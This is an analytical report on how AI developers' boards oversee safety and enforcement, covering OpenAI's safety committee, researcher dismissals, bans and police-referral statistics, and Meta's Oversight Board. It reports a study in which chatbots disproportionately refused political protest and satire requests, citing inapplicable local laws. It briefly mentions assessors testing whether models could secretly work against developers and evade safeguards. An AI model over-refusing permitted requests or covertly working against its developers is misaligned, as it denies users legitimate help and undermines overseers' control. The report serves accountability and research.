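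Managers may find the next delay harder to accept. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and its annualised revenue stayed at roughly $50 billion through the end of November, about 20% below its internal goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees that revenue would be the most important business metric, though he promised to keep prioritising safeguards. The rule that directors must ignore profits on safety issues doesn't bind these employees.

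### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the SSC and also to the company's Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warns that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts.

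Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the researchers for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. The researchers deny leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs. Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Mikita Balesni was working with other AI companies on ways to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes.

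These are the researchers' own explanations, which the SSC could check against OpenAI's files but outsiders can't. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was overseeing, so it had an obvious reason to ask why management dismissed them. The committee could also ask management to notify its chair before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. Managers could still dismiss people for real misconduct, but they would have to explain the decision to someone outside the reporting line.

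Balesni writes in the letter that he discussed his work with board members as well as senior executives. This is encouraging because at least one researcher below the executives had direct contact with the board, but a committee needs many such contacts to hear about problems early.

It is unclear how safe employees now feel using the channels for raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues argue that everyone has to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next. A reviewer who handles violent users would face a similar problem if her manager refused to call the police about a conversation and she wanted to send it to Kolter. She would need to know beforehand whether OpenAI would treat this as reporting a danger or as leaking a user's private messages. California's protected channel for reporting catastrophic risks probably wouldn't cover her.

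The letter asks OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It doesn't ask the SSC to reinstate the researchers, and it doesn't mention bans or police referrals. A written rule on taking concerns to directors would also help reviewers if it covered dangerous users as well as dangerous models.

### Assessors inside the company

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents their work as partly fulfilling the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

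Each assessor has a defined task. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

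Assessors have less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule is unlikely to reassure an employee who doubts a manager's decision. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

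OpenAI has some control over what the assessors publish. Under terms that Apollo announced and Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

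When Apollo and OpenAI disagree about evidence, Apollo's main remedy is publicity. That gives OpenAI a reason to behave well, since a report full of acknowledged gaps would look bad. But Apollo's disclosure terms refer only to "OpenAI" and don't specify whether an executive or a director would make the company's decisions. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover oversight and dispute resolution. Their value to the Safety and Security Committee depends on whether an assessor can take a refused request to the committee without an executive's permission. If executives make the final decision on what assessors may see, directors could receive an independent report that leaves out the evidence they most need.

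The Accord provides for a committee of independent directors to receive outside auditors' reports, and at OpenAI the SSC is the natural choice. The reports could make the SSC less dependent on management for information about models. They would be less useful for judging whether managers keep their promises because, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed.

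No assessor will examine account bans. In these agreements, "monitoring" means watching what models do, not what users do. An outside audit of bans and rejected referrals would need similar access to the enforcement teams but much less technical expertise.

### The missing mission report

OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first anniversary of the restructuring was in late October 2026. OpenAI hadn't published a report when Not For Private Gain looked in September, and there is no sign that one has appeared since. A company can reasonably take some weeks after a year ends to report on it, so this isn't yet strong evidence that OpenAI has broken the agreement.

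The report could fill many of the gaps in Kolter's testimony. Not For Private Gain wants it to disclose when and how the SSC required safeguards or delayed models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it has. The campaigners also want to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether its contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public. They also want the report to cover directors' conflicting loyalties. *OpenAI Report Card* gives the example of OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the SSC member Adam D'Angelo hold shares.

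The duty to publish falls on the company rather than the nonprofit that supervises it, so managers will write the main public account of how well directors oversee them. They are likely to mention delays that made the company look careful, and less likely to mention a warning that never reached the SSC. The SSC could write its own chapter, or at least check the company's description against its own minutes.

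Even the campaigners' list of eight topics doesn't include bans or police referrals. The closest item is a request that OpenAI explain what it means by "safety and security". A clear answer would show whether the SSC has any authority over bans and referrals.

### From releases to bans

Kolter's testimony is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's managers cooperate when the SSC asks them to hold back a model. If the nonprofit gave the committee authority over the referral threshold, managers would probably respect that too, since a new threshold would cost the company far less than a delayed launch. The testimony provides no evidence that the committee has ever had or requested this authority.

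Release decisions reach the committee almost automatically, because management needs the committee's review before a launch. When a reviewer closes an account, the case reaches a director only if somebody decides it deserves attention.

The Hugging Face incident is a better guide to enforcement for this reason, although no user caused it. In June 2026, staff saw suspicious activity and judged that they didn't have to stop the evaluation, much as staff who read Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 had judged that they didn't have to call the police. Both judgments may have looked reasonable at the time, and there is no public sign that either one reached the SSC before the harm occurred. A list of all the warnings about users and models that employees raised and managers dismissed would show much more about how often OpenAI's staff make this mistake than two notorious cases can. The SSC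 can probably ask for such a list already, and Kolter could disclose whether it has done so.

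## What published figures on bans, appeals and referrals show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some enforcement figures, but neither publishes how many warnings managers dismissed. Anthropic reports its bans and appeals every six months but gives no total for police referrals. OpenAI has announced its total referrals for one quarter, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement did not include the number of banned accounts. These figures therefore can't show which company is stricter.

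| Figure | Period | Count | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans | January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Accounts banned for breaking the usage policy, terms of service or rules on supported countries |
| Anthropic's appeals | January–June 2026 | 398,000 | Banned users' requests for a review |
| Anthropic's reversals | January–June 2026 | 42,000 | Successful appeals |
| Anthropic's child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
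| OpenAI's child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Reports to the same center |
| OpenAI's police referrals | July–September 2026 | More than 200 | Referrals about possible violence; unclear whether two reports about one user count once or twice |
| Government requests to OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 794 | Requests for user data, which governments initiate |

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a referral count is 193 reports, a small part of its child-safety total. Anthropic says these concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor. Most of its other child-safety reports concerned abusive images that its software had recognised. A man planning to attack his former workplace would be counted in Anthropic's figures, if at all, only as one of 11.4 million bans.

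### Eight times as many bans

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, when it reported 1.45 million bans. The increase might reflect more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts. Because the company counts accounts rather than people, banning one fraudster with 10,000 accounts would add 10,000 to the total. Without a breakdown by the rule broken, a director couldn't tell from the total whether Anthropic had become stricter about dangerous use.

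Older figures are even harder to compare. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Both times, it described enforcing only its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have started counting more bans or just described the same count more fully. The new wording doesn't explain the latest jump, since it applied to both of the most recent periods.

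Successful appeals rose faster than bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, according to figures from its transparency hub that the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces. The success rate was 3.3%, down from 4.2% a year earlier, but it rose to 10.6% in the first half of 2026.

A faulty classifier might have banned a large group of harmless users whose accounts staff later restored. Reviewers might also have become more lenient, or more harmless users might have learned how to appeal. A committee could check fairly easily whether a faulty classifier was the cause, because the resulting reversals would probably cluster under one rule or within a few weeks.

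### Why the success rate of appeals isn't the error rate

Anthropic's 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of bans that were wrongful. About 11 million of the 11.4 million bans were not appealed, and the users who appealed were not a random sample. A harmless user who relies on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer can open another account instead. But some harmless users will switch to another chatbot without complaining, and some users who broke the rules will appeal because they lose nothing by trying.

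Dividing reversals by all bans gives 0.37%, which is no better as an error rate. It treats every ban without an appeal as correct.

The missing figure is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal. Call it *a*, and suppose that reviewers judge every appeal correctly. Then:

wrongful bans = 42,000 ÷ *a*

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
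| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

All four rows fit Anthropic's published figures. The last row assumes that wrongly banned users appeal at the same rate as other banned users. The success rate of appeals equals the error rate only in that case. Wrongly banned users probably appeal more often, so the true error rate is probably lower than 10.6%, but the published figures don't show how much lower.

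The estimates also depend on how reviewers decided appeals. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrongful bans that users appealed, every estimate in the table would double. If they restored some accounts as a second chance for people who had broken the rules, the estimates would be too high. Some of the appeals concern bans from before January, but this probably matters less because there were far fewer bans in 2025.

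An audit of 400 randomly chosen bans would easily distinguish the first row from the last. Auditors would expect to find about three wrongful bans if the first row were right and about 42 if the last row were. They would have more trouble distinguishing the first row from the second, which implies about seven.

Even a reliable overall error rate could hide a serious problem with safety enforcement. Suppose that 1% of Anthropic's bans, or 114,000, were for dangerous use, and that a third of those were wrongful. Staff would have wrongly treated 38,000 people as dangerous, but these errors would add only a third of a percentage point to the overall rate. The committee would need separate samples for violence, weapons and other serious categories.

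### What banned users say is missing

Some users complain less about the ban itself than about getting no explanation. On Hacker Q&A, which copies discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, a banned Claude user says he did nothing "sketchy". He had been travelling in the United States and may have used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), and he asks whether he can talk to "an actual human" at Anthropic. Another user replies that the company banned all five email accounts on his device without saying why. He adds that he lost another account in March 2026, which he hadn't recently used with Claude.

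These reports come from the anonymous users themselves, and Anthropic may have had good reasons that the users left out. If the reports are accurate, the bans may have had more to do with location or multiple accounts than with dangerous use. The second user alone would add six bans to a count, so the number of bans is not the number of people banned.

*No AI Lockout* asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". A company has some grounds for keeping its reasons vague, because a dangerous user who learns which phrase triggered a classifier can avoid it next time. But staff can tell users which rule they are accused of breaking without revealing how the software detected the violation. That would help an innocent user answer the accusation without making it much easier for a dangerous user to avoid detection.

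Having a person review every appeal would be possible but expensive. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes, the company would need about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Anthropic hasn't published how many people review appeals or how many of the appeals a person reads. It promises on its help page to answer "as soon as we can", while OpenAI has a target of 10 business days.

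### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in one quarter looks like a large increase. A Wall Street Journal report, which AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates to 2 May, cited insiders who put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. The quarterly figure works out to more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many.

Plausible growth in ChatGPT's user numbers could not by itself explain the increase in referrals. Government requests for OpenAI's data offer a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* reports 309 requests in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* reports 794 in the following six months, about 2.6 times as many. Referrals therefore seem to have grown much faster than the authorities' demand for information. OpenAI's looser threshold is a more likely cause.

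Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four may overstate the lasting change. If OpenAI's review of past cases led staff to refer some earlier users during the summer, that figure would include a backlog that won't recur.

The two figures may also cover different things. The earlier one came from insiders and the later one from OpenAI. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* reports the earlier figure as what OpenAI "typically" refers in a year, without naming the year. According to HeadTopics, the Southport Inquiry heard that the 200 referrals specifically concerned credible and imminent attack planning. But Rijo found that one of the two news stories OpenAI linked to as evidence that the referrals were valuable was about cyberstalking in Florida. If OpenAI counts cases like that, its total includes more than planned attacks.

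The other story was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about him, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That means police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, and his case can't be one of the 200. It may still show that a referral can protect a child.

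His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators might read a violent message differently if they could see that the chatbot had suggested the idea or that the conversation began as fiction. A committee should therefore ask what staff send to the police as well as how often.

A higher number of police referrals doesn't show that OpenAI is making better decisions. Suppose the company used to refer five users a quarter to the police, three of them dangerous, and now refers 200. If 13 of the 200 are dangerous, the new policy refers ten more dangerous people and 185 more harmless ones. If 100 are dangerous, it refers 97 more dangerous people and 98 more harmless ones. Directors might reasonably accept the second result and reject the first, but OpenAI would report 200 referrals in both cases.

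The total also doesn't measure how many dangerous users OpenAI still misses. OpenAI says most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user, but the October announcement doesn't give the number of people the company banned for violence without referring them.

The Southport Inquiry has reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which AI systems allegedly helped people plan or carry out mass-casualty attacks. HeadTopics reports that the cases involved 11 models and that OpenAI's Brian Fishman found the number of cases unsurprising given how many people use ChatGPT. The rate of missed cases can't be calculated from the list because it leaves out people whom a referral stopped. A committee could still ask how many of the attackers on the list had accounts that OpenAI flagged beforehand, and what staff did about those accounts.

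### Figures a committee would need

Anthropic's transparency hub and OpenAI's October announcement leave out the figures directors would find most useful. The most important are error rates for bans and referrals, estimated from a sample of cases, with the bans grouped by the rule the user allegedly broke.

Directors also need to know how long it takes to call the police after the first flag on a user who may be about to attack someone, and how long it takes to answer a banned user's appeal. Averages would be misleading for both. If staff handled 199 urgent referrals within an hour and left one for a week, the median would be no more than an hour, but the committee should spend its time on the week-long delay.

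A count of repeat accounts is not enough to judge how well a developer detects banned users who return. If OpenAI caught twice as many this year, its detection might have improved, or twice as many might have tried to return. Staff could test the system by banning some accounts of their own, opening new ones and measuring how many the software catches. Auditors should also check how often the software links an innocent person to somebody else's ban, which could easily happen on a shared computer.

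Figures on the outcomes of referrals are the hardest to obtain because they depend on what the police tell the company. A committee could ask staff to record whether officers already knew the person, visited them, made an arrest or never replied. Arrests alone would be a poor measure of success because an arrest doesn't prove that the person was dangerous. Also, if an officer's visit persuades someone to get help and hand over a gun, the case may end without charges and look like a false alarm.

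The EU's Digital Services Act requires covered services to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Online platforms must also report the median time they take to decide complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. Figures for those features wouldn't show how long an American user waits for an answer about a banned account. A classifier's error rate also differs from the error rate for bans, because reviewers clear some of the false flags.

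OpenAI could fill some of these gaps in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027 and then update every six months. The report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't promised to include the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country, and that it will itself decide which findings are "meaningful".

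The first report will also be hard to compare with later ones, because most of the period it covers will predate the system for ending violent chats and pausing accounts that OpenAI announced on 30 October. If bans for violence fall in 2027, readers will also need the number of paused accounts and ended chats, since OpenAI may be pausing accounts that it would previously have banned.

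## What Meta's Oversight Board shows about outside review of bans

OpenAI will choose the figures in its own safety report, and Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews appeals against its own bans. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside body, the Oversight Board, overrule some of its decisions. The Board is the nearest working example of independent review of account bans, but it differs from what an AI developer would need. Its members aren't Meta's directors, and they mostly review public posts on social media, whereas chatbot users are usually banned over private conversations.

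### How a case reaches the Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the members selected their first cases in October 2020. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives shouldn't make such important decisions about content on their own. Meta funds the Board through a trust, so its managers don't pay the members directly.

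According to the Oversight Board's website (2024), a user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a decision about content to the Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear and examines whether Meta's decision fitted the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor and one of the Board's 20 members, told Lawfare that he thinks of this as a kind of judicial review, with Meta's rules in place of statutes.

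Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a case, such as an order to restore a post, unless doing so could break the law. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, such as rewriting the rule that led staff to remove the post, but it may reject them. A body with the same powers over OpenAI could make it restore a novelist's account but could only advise it to change its referral threshold, which affects far more people.

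The Board has even less power over bans. Its charter and bylaws don't let it hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, although such users have complained to its members since 2020. It got its first case about a permanent ban only because Meta referred one, as a pilot.

### The banned Instagram account

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, describes five posts from an account with more than 70,000 followers. Two showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of a sexual relationship with a public figure. The other two used an anti-gay slur against politicians and called for the deportation of a couple photographed on public transport.

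Meta restricted the account ten times in the year before the ban. Those restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, so he could still publish posts, including the threats. The journalist eventually complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the matter to internal teams. In the first review, Meta removed the post with the sexual insult but missed the threats. After a second complaint, reviewers found both bullseye posts and banned the account and others belonging to the same user.

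The Board upheld the ban. It judged that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist and that they also encouraged the user's followers to threaten her. The Board has protected some violent political language because the speakers plainly didn't mean it literally, but it saw no sign of that here. The user had also ignored many warnings, so the Board thought a lesser penalty wouldn't have kept the journalist safe.

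This was a fairly easy case. One member of the public wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) that the user had done more than enough to earn a permanent ban, which made the case a poor illustration of the problem. Meta wrote in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that it found the case significant and difficult because safety, free expression and dignity conflicted. Either way, Meta chose the case, and as long as only Meta can refer bans, it can keep its most embarrassing ones away from the Board.

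The Board also heard about other bans through public comments. It received more than 750 that met its terms, most from users who didn't understand why Meta was banning them or thought the stated reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. The comments show that hundreds of people were unhappy enough with the ordinary appeals process to write to a body that couldn't restore their accounts. They can't be used to estimate how often Meta bans people wrongly, because the Board didn't investigate the claims as cases and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in.

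### The Board's criticisms

The Board was harsher about the threats Meta had missed than about the ban itself. Meta hadn't reviewed either bullseye post promptly, and it found them only because the journalist had contacts at the company. The members wrote that someone without contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to the user, because earlier penalties might have persuaded him to stop.

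Meta's published rules were hard to follow and in places contradictory. On one page, the company warned users that they might be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), while on another it gave the number as ten. It had not published all the penalties an Instagram user could face before a ban. Because Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, it had almost no penalties between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing the account.

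Meta based the decision to ban someone for a single extreme violation on factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board thought this wording was so broad that two reviewers could reach different results on the same evidence. It wanted a more detailed framework that still left room for context, because reviewers who follow a checklist rigidly can miss a threat that doesn't match it. OpenAI's referral criteria raise the same difficulty.

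Many commenters also suspected that software had decided both the ban and the appeal, because Meta rejected some appeals within moments. The Board called these accounts anecdotal and didn't establish how many appeals Meta automates. But it argued that an appeal is useless if the company just runs the case through the same software again, and that users should know what part automation played.

In its ruling, the Board gave little guidance on when a company should call the police. Meta told the Board that the only reason it had not referred the threats to the police was that the journalist had already reported them by the time staff reviewed them. The Board recorded this explanation and did not need to decide how dangerous a user must seem before Meta reports him.

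### Principles and Meta's response

The Board published five principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. It wrote them for social media, but a chatbot developer could adopt most of them.

| Principle | What it would require of a chatbot developer |
|---|---|
| Clear rules on bans | Explain which violations bring an immediate ban and which bring lesser penalties first |
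| Detailed reasons | Tell the user which rule he broke, and whether software or a government request played a part |
| Shared warnings about violent threats | Tell other companies about users who credibly threaten serious violence |
| Fair appeals | Let users argue their case in writing, and prioritise human review of borderline cases |
| Detailed public figures | Publish bans by type of rule, region and language, and the number also referred to the police |

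Following the last principle would fill some of the largest gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. If OpenAI published the number of bans for violence alongside its referrals, outsiders could at least see whether a rise in referrals came from more bans or from a lower threshold.

Sharing warnings is riskier. The user in this case kept posting on other companies' platforms, and someone banned from ChatGPT can open an account with Claude the same evening. A warning might help the second company notice him. But if the first company had banned a harmless novelist, sharing the warning could lead every large chatbot company to repeat the error. A warning programme would need a way to withdraw a warning after a successful appeal.

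Meta had promised to implement the ruling, but the Board agreed with the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations, but the Board instead issued five principles, which don't require a response. There is no public sign that Meta has responded to them or changed its ban rules because of them. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts.

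Meanwhile, Meta is relying more on software. Employees told The Guardian that whole teams of human reviewers had disappeared and that the AI replacing them struggled with nuance, especially outside English, according to Omni's *Intern kritik på Meta mot allt mer AI-moderering*. Meta replied that its AI systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. That could be an improvement, but the figure doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed threats. It also doesn't address the Board's point about appeals, because a person may catch mistakes that the software would repeat.

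### Counting its successes

The Board can rule on very few cases. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an unsigned copy of a press article, describes its decisions as a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. Even 1,000 rulings on two million requests would cover only one in 2,000. For nearly every user who appeals, the Board matters only if Meta changes its rules or improves its enforcement.

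The Oversight Board and Meta both keep count of the Board's recommendations, and both have reasons to want the figures to look good. The Board says on its website that it has made more than 250 recommendations and that Meta has implemented or is implementing 60% of them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own count, which is that it had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. The unsigned article cites another Board figure, that Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of the recommendations.

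Both percentages may be right, since agreeing to change something is easier than changing it. Neither is weighted by importance. If Meta clarified six help pages and refused to change four rules that affected millions of people, it would score 60%. Meta may also never finish a recommendation that is "in progress". It would be better to measure each recommendation's effect, for example by checking whether Meta wrongly banned fewer people after changing a rule.

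Meta can go years without following the Board's advice, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* reports that Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account linked to the American protest movement No Kings, and had restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign. The Board said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the first mistake and that specialist reviewers should have seen the second case. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to set benchmarks for its election work and publish the results. The Board said that four years later Meta still had no adequate public measures of how well its enforcement worked.

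Still, the public can read why the Board upheld the Instagram ban, where it thought Meta had failed, and what evidence the Board lacked. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has far more power over its company, but the public doesn't know which two models it asked OpenAI to delay.

### Changes made without the Board

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programmes and weaken rules that protected immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at Meta. He did not consult the Board, and one of its co-chairs later called the changes a surprise.

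A coalition of more than 250 civil society groups, fact-checkers and rights advocates then urged all the members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued in its letter that the Board had "no real power" and that members who stayed on helped Meta appear accountable. Members of Congress called the Board toothless. Another group of critics concluded that the experiment had failed if Meta could make its biggest change to content moderation since the Board's creation without consulting the Board.

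The co-chairs replied that they were investigating how the new policies affected their current cases, and that they would keep issuing binding decisions and making recommendations that Meta had to answer. This is a reasonable defence of staying. If the members had resigned, users would have lost the only outsiders who could make Meta restore a post, and Meta would have kept its new rules. But the Board had no say in writing those rules, and Meta has never needed its consent to such changes.

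Critics also doubt that the members can be independent while Meta pays for their work. Just Security has called the Board the only attempt so far at independent governance of a platform, but counts its origin in the company among its flaws. The June ruling is some evidence of independence, since the members criticised Meta at length while agreeing with its decision. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) reports that the Board recently secured enough funding to continue through 2028. A grant for several years makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a single ruling. Meta's control over which bans the Board sees may be a more serious problem than the money, because members can't criticise a decision that never reaches them.

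### Its approach to AI companies

The Board wants to work beyond Meta. In July 2026, it published its first research on a subject not directly related to social media moderation. Board member Nic Suzor led the work with two of the Board's staff, according to the Oversight Board (2026). They sent requests about political criticism to ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some asked for protest materials and others for satire about political violence, and each named a particular government or leader.

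The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech than against governments that permit it, and the difference was statistically significant. They often cited local laws to justify refusing, even though the researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza called this "extended censorship by proxy" in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board suggested that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output.

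The study covers what models refuse to write, not which users their developers ban. The researchers didn't need the companies' help because anyone can send a chatbot a prompt. They couldn't study bans this way, because they would need the developers' files to tell whether a banned user had been planning an attack or writing a thriller.

Two of the Board's members made their own proposals that month in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want oversight that is independent of the company and applies standards accepted around the world, with its decisions and the company's responses made public. They credit Anthropic with doing more than many of its competitors and mention its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but as far as the public record shows, the Trust has never ruled on a user's ban.

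On 1 October, the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter calls for an oversight body that has diverse members, doesn't work in isolation and is independent of the companies it supervises. Two days earlier, in the White House Accord, developers had promised committees of directors. Those committees would struggle to meet the independence condition, because even a director who is independent of management owes duties to the company.

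The Board stands to gain from this argument because a second client would improve its credibility and bring in money that doesn't come from Meta, as the unsigned article points out. That doesn't make the Board's advice wrong, but developers could reasonably ask whether another outside body would do the job better.

No AI developer has publicly taken up the offer so far. Engadget noted in July that no company other than Meta had openly shown interest in working with the Board, and no developer appears to have answered the October letter in public. Developers have accepted outside assessment of their models, as OpenAI did in November, but have not let an outside body rule on their bans. An assessor can recommend better tests, but a body with the Board's powers could order a company to reinstate a customer that the company considered dangerous.

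### Reviewing bans from a chatbot

Much of the Board's method would work for reviewing wrongful bans by AI developers. A banned user could explain in writing that he was researching a novel, and agree to let the reviewers read his conversations. The reviewers could compare those conversations with the developer's rules, question its staff and publish their reasons. Meta answered all the questions the Board asked about the Instagram account, so a company can cooperate with this kind of inquiry without handing over its detection software.

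The reviewers should choose their own cases, though, rather than rely only on appeals. At the rate Anthropic received appeals in the first half of 2026, a body that decided 50 a year would review about one in 16,000. It would learn more from a random sample of bans and from the cases Anthropic's staff found hardest.

A body reviewing chats would find it more difficult to issue public rulings. Readers can judge the Board's reasoning about a bullseye on a journalist's face because the image was on Instagram and they can picture it. A private conversation might run to hundreds of messages, some of them about the user's illness or family. The Board left out details of the Instagram case to protect the journalist, and a body reviewing chats could do the same to protect the user. But if it removed everything that might identify the user, the public might not be able to tell whether the ruling was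 sensible.

The harm is different too. The bullseye posts could frighten the journalist and encourage tens of thousands of followers, whatever the user meant to do. Nobody else reads a private conversation with a chatbot, so it can't intimidate its target or incite other people. Reviewers of a chatbot ban would mostly have to judge whether the chatbot was helping the user prepare an attack and whether he was likely to carry it out. The Board's members are experts on social media and free expression, but a body reviewing chatbot bans would also need experts on threats of violence.

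Cases where the developer should have acted but didn't would be the hardest to review. The journalist saw the posts and complained until Meta acted, but the target of a threat made in a private chat can't see it. The developer would have to send the outside body the referrals it rejected, with enough of each file to judge the decision. The users in those files wouldn't have agreed to let anyone outside the company read their messages, so the body would need strict limits on access.

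Outside review also could not handle emergencies. The Board can speed up its work, but it took 135 days from selecting the Instagram case to publishing its decision, and the account was already closed. Outside reviewers could only examine urgent decisions afterward and recommend a different threshold.

If an outside body had taken Jesse Van Rootselaar's case as soon as OpenAI banned her in June 2025, and worked at the pace of the Instagram ruling, it would have finished by mid-November at the latest, almost three months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But under rules like Meta's, only OpenAI could have referred the case to it.

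## Studies of board oversight in hospitals, banks and aircraft manufacturing

Nobody has measured whether AI developers with stronger boards make better decisions about bans or police referrals. There are only a few large developers, and none publishes how many harmless users it banned or how many dangerous ones it missed. Hospitals and banks are easier to study because researchers can compare results across hundreds of them. Aircraft makers are about as rare as AI developers, but outside experts spent a year examining Boeing after its directors set up a safety committee.

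### Hospital boards

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, health researchers at Harvard, surveyed the board chairs of American nonprofit hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that 722 of the 922 chairs surveyed replied, while the health journalists' association AHCJ (2009) gives the sample as 1,000. Only 44% of the chairs put quality of care among their top two criteria for judging their chief executive (O'Reilly 2009). Few had any training in quality of care, according to PSNet's *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010).

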